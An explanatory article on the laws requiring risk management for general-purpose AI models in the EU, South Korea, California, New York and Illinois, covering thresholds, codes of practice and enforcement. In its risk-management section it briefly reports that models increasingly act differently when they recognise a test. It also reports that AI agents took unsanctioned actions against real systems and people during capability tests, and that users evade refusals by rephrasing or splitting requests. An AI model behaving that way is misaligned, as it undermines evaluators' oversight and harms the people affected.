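# Legal requirements for managing the risks of general-purpose AI

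## General-purpose AI, its risk management, and the laws that now require it

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. For some years their developers have, mostly by choice, tested new models for dangerous abilities, restricted what the models will help users do, and published some account of these practices. The European Union, South Korea, and the US states of California, New York and Illinois now require parts of this by law.

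### What the term covers

General-purpose AI models are trained rather than written line by line. In deep learning, the method behind today's models, a program processes very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that. Because a model's abilities come out of training, sometimes unpredictably, even its developer has no complete list of what it can do.

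The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on AI, defines "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63). *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the definition's requirements. The model must display "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and others must be able to integrate it into a variety of further systems. The definition applies regardless of how the company brings the model to market, but it excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

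The Act also distinguishes models from AI systems for legal certainty (*Recital 97*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Roughly, the model is the trained network and the system is the product built around it, including its interface, filters and tools. The same model can be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a hospital's note-taking software. The US state laws use a narrower term, "frontier model", which identifies general-purpose models by the amount of computation used to train them.

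### Why rules on use fall short

Much product law sets rules according to a product's use, so a dentist's drill must meet different rules from a builder's. The first draft of the AI Act did not mention general-purpose models, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*; lawmakers added them as generative AI spread.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no leading developer and must govern models from elsewhere. They explain that dangerous capabilities are difficult to manage because training fixes them in the model, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application shows them all. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the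 images may appear wherever the model is used.

A regulator responsible for one sector sees only some of a general-purpose model's uses. A health regulator may inspect a hospital's note-taking software, and a bank supervisor may inspect a bank's assistant, but neither has much reason to check whether the underlying model can break into computer networks. People who want to use it for that will not apply for approval. Bengio and colleagues add that a small number of models now supports products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them. Even developers struggle to track everything their models do after release.

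Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, argues that countries without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining the leading companies and should regulate how AI is deployed instead. That approach suits some harms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. These harmful outputs are fairly easy to describe in advance. Harmful code is harder to define, because a security tester and a criminal may want the same code to break into a server.

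### The risk management cycle

The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, a definition reproduced in *Article 3 Definitions* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A developer can therefore reduce risk by making a harm less likely or less severe. Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance, which connects the other three. In plainer terms, this means identifying, assessing, reducing, monitoring and documenting risks.

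Suppose a company is about to release a model that programs very well, and wants to know whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

It starts by identifying how that could happen, usually through threat modelling, in which staff work out who might attack what and which steps would need help. For example, a criminal gang without skilled programmers might want to break into a hospital's network. The gang would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code to exploit it, and then move through the network undetected. At each step, staff ask how much the model adds to what the gang could already do with existing tools, which some companies call marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.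 That figure dates from before December 2025, and newer models would probably score higher.

Next, the company tests the model by giving it programs with known flaws and counting how many flaws it finds and how many it can exploit. The company also sets up a red team, people who play the attacker and change tactics as they learn how the model responds. The results mean little unless thresholds were set beforehand. OpenAI's 2025 framework set two: "High", for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical", for abilities that could open unprecedented ones.

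A low score is only weak evidence that a model is safe, however, because red teams with little time or access miss things, and models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Testing also carries its own risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

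If the model exceeds the risk threshold, the company has to reduce the risk. It can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, release the model to a small group first, or limit its strongest hacking abilities to security researchers whose identity it has checked. Users get around refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that look harmless individually, so developers layer several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Each layer also has drawbacks. In a summary for Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, lawyers point out that cyber capabilities are dual-use, so restrictions on harmful uses can slow down defenders who are looking for the same flaws to fix them.

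Somebody must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that decision before release. This may be the weakest part of the cycle, since every earlier step feeds into a judgment that the company makes alone and under commercial pressure.

After release, the company monitors usage for signs of attack planning and closes the accounts responsible. If an attack succeeds anyway, the staff should revisit their threat model, because they either missed a scenario or rated it too low. This monitoring depends on the model running on the company's own servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and ignore a recall.

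The company documents its work throughout this process. It writes down what it tested and found, usually in a "model card" or "system card" that it publishes with the model. It also records who had the authority to approve the release. The most general of these documents is the safety framework, which states in advance how the developer identifies, assesses and reduces severe risks, and who decides. Outsiders know about the rest of the cycle mainly through these documents, which helps explain why lawmakers have so often started with them.

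### How voluntary practice grew

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risks throughout development and deployment. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024.

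*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists the twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A shared element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would pose a severe risk and the company must add protections. Developers often write this as an if-then commitment to take certain measures if the model has a certain capability.

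The thresholds look similar, but they trigger different responses. In the cyberattack example, under the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" level and called for development to stop at "critical". Microsoft's called for further review and mitigation at both of its upper levels. Anthropic was still assessing cyber operations. NVIDIA scored models from one to five, and the top score required approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. The same test result could therefore have blocked a model's release at one company and led to a committee review at another.

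There is good reason to doubt that companies will always keep such promises on their own. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and many of the people hurt by a cyberattack are neither users nor shareholders of the developer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also point out that the frameworks face few outside checks and typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Even so, the frameworks have sometimes worked as if-then commitments should. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed.

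Overall, they found that risk management remained largely voluntary, though a few regulatory regimes had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Their evidence ended in December 2025. Since then, the Californian and South Korean laws have taken effect, New York has amended its law, Illinois has passed one, and the EU has gained the power to enforce its law.

The finding holds up well elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but excluding the United States and China, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier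 AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports similar results from a different sample, in which fewer than 30% of 24 countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The five regimes

| Jurisdiction | Legal name | Adopted | In force | Enforcing body | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (EU AI Act), Chapter V | 13 June 2024 | 1 August 2024; model duties apply from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documentation for general-purpose models; risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced |
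| South Korea | Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (AI Basic Act) | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Risk management for the largest systems; separate duties for "high-impact" uses |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | Published safety framework; incident reports |
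| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General | Close to California's |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | July 2026 | In phases from 2027 | Attorney General | Close to California's and New York's, with outside audits |

The EU was the first to act, but it moved slowly. Providers, the companies that develop a model or have it developed and place it on the market under their own name, have had duties since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, received information from providers and pressed them to improve their practices. The Commission calls these exchanges "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI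 Act obligations*. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that sets out ways to meet the duties. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A week earlier, the July 2026 amending regulation, generally known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in listed sensitive uses or in regulated products. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities.

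The Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Delay would have been harder to justify for these duties, because providers already had a code of practice to work from and the Commission supervises them without needing a national authority. The only direct change to the chapter is procedural. The Commission still assesses whether a code of practice is adequate and publishes its assessment, but it can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act. Lawmakers removed that power on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect.

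South Korea combined the two approaches in a single statute. Bengio and colleagues describe its requirements for "high-impact" systems, which depend on whether a system is used in a critical sector. The statute also imposes a separate safety duty that depends on the scale of a system's training.

In the United States, an early attempt to regulate general-purpose AI failed in California. The state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, commission yearly outside audits and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It would also have let the Attorney General sue over serious harm. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size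 and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a better basis for legislation. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, emphasized transparency through more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of adverse events, and outside evaluation. Wiener rewrote the bill accordingly as SB 53, which kept the written safety framework and the duty to report incidents but dropped the shutdown requirement and the yearly audits. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

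In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill than California's, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to resemble California's law, which it did in March 2026. Developers can now largely comply with both laws using the same paperwork. The rewrite removed the release ban, the one provision that would have legally limited the decision to release a model.

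Illinois's Act, signed in July 2026, keeps the framework and incident reports from the shared model and also requires outside audits, an idea California had dropped two years earlier after SB 1047.

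## What makes a risk management practice a legal duty

A developer might test its new model for hacking ability before release because it promised to, because a code recommends it, because a law requires it to publish how it tests, or because a law forbids it to release a dangerous model. The test may be identical in all four cases, but they differ in what a regulator can do if the developer skips the test or does it badly.

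### Four legal forms

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no AI law requires a company to make or keep. The pledges that 16 developers signed in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary commitments. A company that drops such a promise may lose its customers' trust, and one that lies about it may break general consumer-protection law, but an AI regulator cannot enforce the promise itself.

A compliance code describes one accepted way of meeting a general duty set by law. Ignoring the code is not itself an offence, but a company that does so must show that it meets the law by other means.

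Under a duty to disclose, the company must publish or report something, such as how it tests and what it found. The company breaches this duty if it says nothing or makes a false statement, but not if it runs a poor test and describes it honestly.

A duty to reach a safety result lets the company choose its methods but requires the model itself to be safe enough. Careful paperwork does not excuse releasing a model that falls short.

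Actual statutes mix these forms. Many provisions also require a process, meaning that the company must assess its risks or run tests. These process duties require more than disclosure, but no provision specifies how safe the model has to be at the end.

| Provision | Form | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Process, with some elements of a safety result | Failing to evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents or secure the model |
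| EU Code of Practice | Compliance code | Nothing directly; a provider that departs from it must prove compliance another way |
| California, SB 53 | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the company's own framework | Not publishing, misleading the public, or departing from the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California |
| New York, original release ban (repealed before it took effect) | Safety result | Releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" |
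| Illinois Act (framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus an outside audit | As in California, or not commissioning the audit |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Process, plus reports to the ministry | Not running the safety programme or not submitting its results |

New York's original ban was the only pure safety-result duty among these provisions, and its short life shows why legislators find such duties difficult. The statute defined "critical harm" but left "unreasonable risk" for later regulation or litigation to settle, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Governor Hochul complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. A developer would have had to guess how much catastrophic risk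 a court would later call reasonable. This vagueness was probably not a fatal defect, since courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. But courts can usually compare a defendant's conduct with established trade practice, and frontier developers still disagree about theirs.

### The European Union's layers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, their cybersecurity must be "adequate", both for the model and for the hardware that runs it.

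These duties are binding but not specific. Article 55 does not list tests or set a maximum level of remaining risk. The words "mitigate" and "adequate" suggest that providers must achieve a result, and the Commission could find that a provider had done too little, but a provider could not tell from the Act alone how much is enough.

Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice, and the current one dates from 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models. It also has a chapter on safety and security for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, which turns the four duties into detailed commitments, starting with a written safety framework.

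Harmonised standards will form the third layer. European standards bodies adopt them at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law. A provider that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming it complies, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The Code carries less weight, since providers may merely "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance, and Article 55 allows this only until a harmonised standard is published. No such standard exists yet for the Article 55 duties, so providers may be relying on the Code for years.

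### What signing the Code does

A company signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form, which someone with authority to bind the company should sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company may leave out a chapter, but it then loses the easier way to prove compliance on that subject. It may withdraw from the Code at any time. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and signatories have to sign any updated text again, so an update cannot add to their commitments without their agreement.

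Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. That allowance has ended, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what the provider is doing.

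So a provider that doesn't sign the Code may end up working through it anyway. Lawyers at Bristows concluded that refusing to sign might be more trouble than it was worth. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry asked how voluntary the Code really was.

The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and adds nothing to the Act. That is legally correct, but recent developments suggest that the Code is becoming more important in practice. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, these requests show that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, which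 would make the chapters the standard for all providers, including those that have not signed.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines one commitment in the safety chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment by its literal wording, context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law such as proportionality. Lawyers normally reserve these methods for legislation. The AI Office is likely to read the Code closely in a dispute with a provider.

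### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others, such as Fastweb, Pleias and Bria AI, are much smaller. The safety chapter matters only to providers of the most advanced models, so perhaps only half a dozen of the 21 signatures count for risk management.

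xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For risk management, it is in the same position as companies that signed every chapter.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, but this did not release it from Article 55 of the AI Act. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, he complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If he is right about scope, Meta has lost little by refusing, because a provider need only satisfy the Act. If he is wrong, Meta must still take the same measures or equivalent ones,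 and will find it harder to prove that it has complied.

Google signed the Code but said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories.

### The American form: companies write the rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) instead requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The statute lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside assessors, but leaves the substance to the company.

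SB 53 makes a company's voluntary commitments enforceable mainly through the words "comply with", although the company chooses what those commitments say. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test until an outside laboratory has checked the model's safeguards. If the company releases such a model without the check, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty. If the framework had not included this commitment, the same release would have been lawful under this part of SB 53.

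SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This applies to statements made anywhere, including in interviews and blog posts. The prohibition covers all frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

The legislature explained its choice in the findings at the start of SB 53. It found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It also wrote that the aim is "to create more transparency", while collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 contains no general duty to take that care.

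New York copied the core of this arrangement with slightly different wording. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A court might find that a vague framework satisfies California's text but not New York's. New York also gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, including further reporting or publication requirements, a power that California's agency lacks, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The regulator could therefore add detail without new legislation.

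Illinois also requires companies to write, implement and comply with a framework, but its law takes effect in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements for whistleblower protection and for a company's disclosure statement to the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and those for the framework and audits on 1 January 2028. Before 2028, an Illinois regulator cannot hold a company to its framework under this law, though California's regulator can do so under California law.

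### South Korea's ladder

South Korea has rules at four levels. The AI Basic Act, at the top, contains the duties. An enforcement decree determines who must comply, including which foreign companies, and sets procedures. Ministerial notices specify what a company must do and by when. Guidelines, at the bottom, offer methods, examples and forms. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts of the lower three levels, which the ministry published in September 2025.

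The rules on measuring training compute show how the levels relate. The Act imposes safety duties on the largest systems. The draft safety notice set the threshold at 10^26 operations, with additional risk-based criteria, and required companies with covered systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. They would have to send the results to the ministry within three months of confirmation that they were covered, and again within a month of a material change. The draft guidelines described three ways to calculate the number of operations, using theoretical estimates, statistical methods or hardware logs. The guidelines are not binding, so a company could use another method, but it would still have to persuade the ministry that its figure was right.

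This resembles the EU's arrangement, except that the Korean notices are binding, whereas the EU has put the corresponding detail in a voluntary code. On paper, then, South Korea's process duty is among the firmest of the five regimes. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer in Seoul, doubts that it will matter much. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, he pointed out that the ministry planned a grace period for all fines, which it likened in its own documents to a regulatory moratorium, and that fines would not exceed 30 million won (about $22,500). The duty is still legally binding during the grace period, but companies have less reason to comply quickly.

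### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) gives the fullest defence of relying on disclosure and process rather than on a safety result. This Carnegie Endowment report has thirteen authors, with Scott Singer as lead writer. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. The argument in *Trust but Verify* has four steps.

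Frontier companies are generally best placed to design risk management for their own models because they hold much of the relevant technical expertise. Their staff know where the models tend to fail, and a legislature could not have written a good test for autonomous hacking in 2024. However, this expertise does not remove the commercial pressure to release models early.

AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 reflects this worry by requiring a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". But the danger of locking in mistakes is mainly a reason to keep details out of statutes. Although the EU's Code and Korea's notices are detailed, officials can revise them without passing a new law.

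The third step is that disclosure produces evidence. If every large developer has to publish its thresholds, summarise its assessments and report incidents, lawmakers can see which practices work and write better rules later. The quality of this evidence is uncertain because companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The state will know more than outside researchers, who would otherwise do much of the work of comparing practices.

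Finally, government has to be able to check what the companies say rather than take it on trust. The Carnegie paper accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and it calls SB 53 a first step. In Europe, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the EU's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results.

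A company can comply with SB 53 by keeping a weak promise. A developer whose framework blocks a risky release and one whose framework only sends it to a committee both comply if they follow their frameworks. But if the stricter company breaks its promise once, it faces a penalty that the other does not. This gives companies a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. They can also loosen a promise later without anyone's approval, although SB 53 requires them to publish a material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

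Defenders of SB 53 reply that even a weak framework is public, so customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with stricter ones. They also point out that the statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company cannot omit the hard ones, and that a company risks a false-statement claim if it describes a weak practice as a strong one. They add that SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that follows a weak framework can still be sued for negligence if someone gets hurt.

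Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls Illinois's audits a move to independent verification. The audits will help establish whether companies tell the truth, but an honest company with a weak framework should still pass. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the statute's requirements and on its internal controls.

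These replies only partly answer the objection. Publicity works only if someone acts on what they read, and negligence suits come after the harm. The objection is weaker in the EU, where Article 55 sets a standard independent of the company's own document, so the Commission can tell a provider that its promise was too weak to begin with.

### Countries on the boundary

China's binding AI rules mostly do not address frontier risks, such as loss of control or help with weapons. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI services have required providers to keep prohibited content out of their models' answers. This comes close to requiring a safety result, with the state deciding what counts as unsafe. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. For frontier risks,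 China has relied on guidance that companies need not follow, notably its AI Safety Governance Framework. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, but this plan does not yet impose any duty on developers.

A statute does not always create an enforceable duty. Japan's 2025 AI promotion law, for example, directs businesses to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate problems and give advice. But it contains no penalties and does not require developers to assess or reduce the risks of frontier models.

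The United Kingdom has no statute for general-purpose models. Existing regulators apply existing law to particular uses, such as medical devices or financial advice. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

The US federal government also relies on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. President Biden's October 2023 executive order did require developers to report large training runs and their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under these agreements alone, a developer that stopped cooperating with the Center would not violate any federal AI statute. But if the developer's published framework promised that the Center would test each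 new model, California could enforce that promise.

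## Which models and companies are covered

Most AI developers have none of these risk management duties. All five regimes start with a model's training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The three US states add a revenue test, and South Korea adds two conditions.

| Regime | Compute line | Other conditions | Who has the heaviest duties |
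|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Above 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest the result, and the Commission can add models below the line | The provider |
| California, New York, Illinois | Above 10^26 | Broad training data, general output, adaptable to many tasks | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea | 10^26 or more | State-of-the-art technology, and likely widespread and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights | The developer that trained the system |

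These figures are the total number of operations used to train a model. Some English summaries of the Korean law, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, give its threshold in operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed.

### The European presumption

The EU sets a lower compute threshold for general-purpose models and a higher one for models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers whose models meet only the lower threshold have documentation and copyright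 duties but do not have to manage systemic risk.

The AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because this is hard to check, Article 51 presumes that a model meets the test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will reach it. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. Notification may therefore be due before the model has been trained.

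The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, usually benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission treats those as part of the risk management that the Act requires. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. Since the comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, a provider should find it easier in 2027 than in 2025 to make this argument for a new model trained with 2×10^25 operations.

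The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include benchmark results and the number of registered users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers or courts.

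### The American line

The three states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that President Biden's revoked 2023 executive order used the same figure.

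Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a test based on spending on compute, but Cooley reports that the March 2026 rewrite replaced it with California's revenue test. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same revenue threshold for the signed Illinois Act.

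A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2×10^26 operations would therefore be a frontier developer but would not have to write a safety framework. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly also limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory could train the same model without becoming a frontier developer.

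The shared American text has no procedures like the EU's for contesting or designating a model. A developer whose model is just above the threshold cannot seek an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless, and an Attorney General cannot apply the law to a dangerous model just below the threshold.

### South Korea's three conditions

The safety duties in Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act apply only to systems that meet all three conditions in the enforcement decree. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a system must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, use cutting-edge technology, and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on basic rights. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* also includes effects on life and safety in the last condition.

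No model appears to have been officially recognised as meeting this test. When the law took effect in January 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. In November, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) explained the three conditions without naming a model that met them.

This is probably not because every model is too small, since Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts a handful of models above 10^26 operations. Those models likely use cutting-edge technology, and some have so many users that they could plausibly have serious effects on safety or rights. The ministry may read the last condition narrowly, or it may lack the developers' compute figures. It also has little reason to decide soon, since its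 grace period covers most investigations as well as fines.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

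A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (70×10^9) × (15×10^12) operations, or 6.3×10^24.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | European Union | US states | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 | Below the systemic-risk line | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Below | Below |
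| 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8×10^26 | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Frontier model | Meets the compute condition |

Training the smallest of these models takes well over 10^23 operations, so its provider has the EU's basic documentation and copyright duties. The middle row matches the figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The largest model exceeds every compute threshold, but its developer has the full American duties only if the developer also meets the revenue test.

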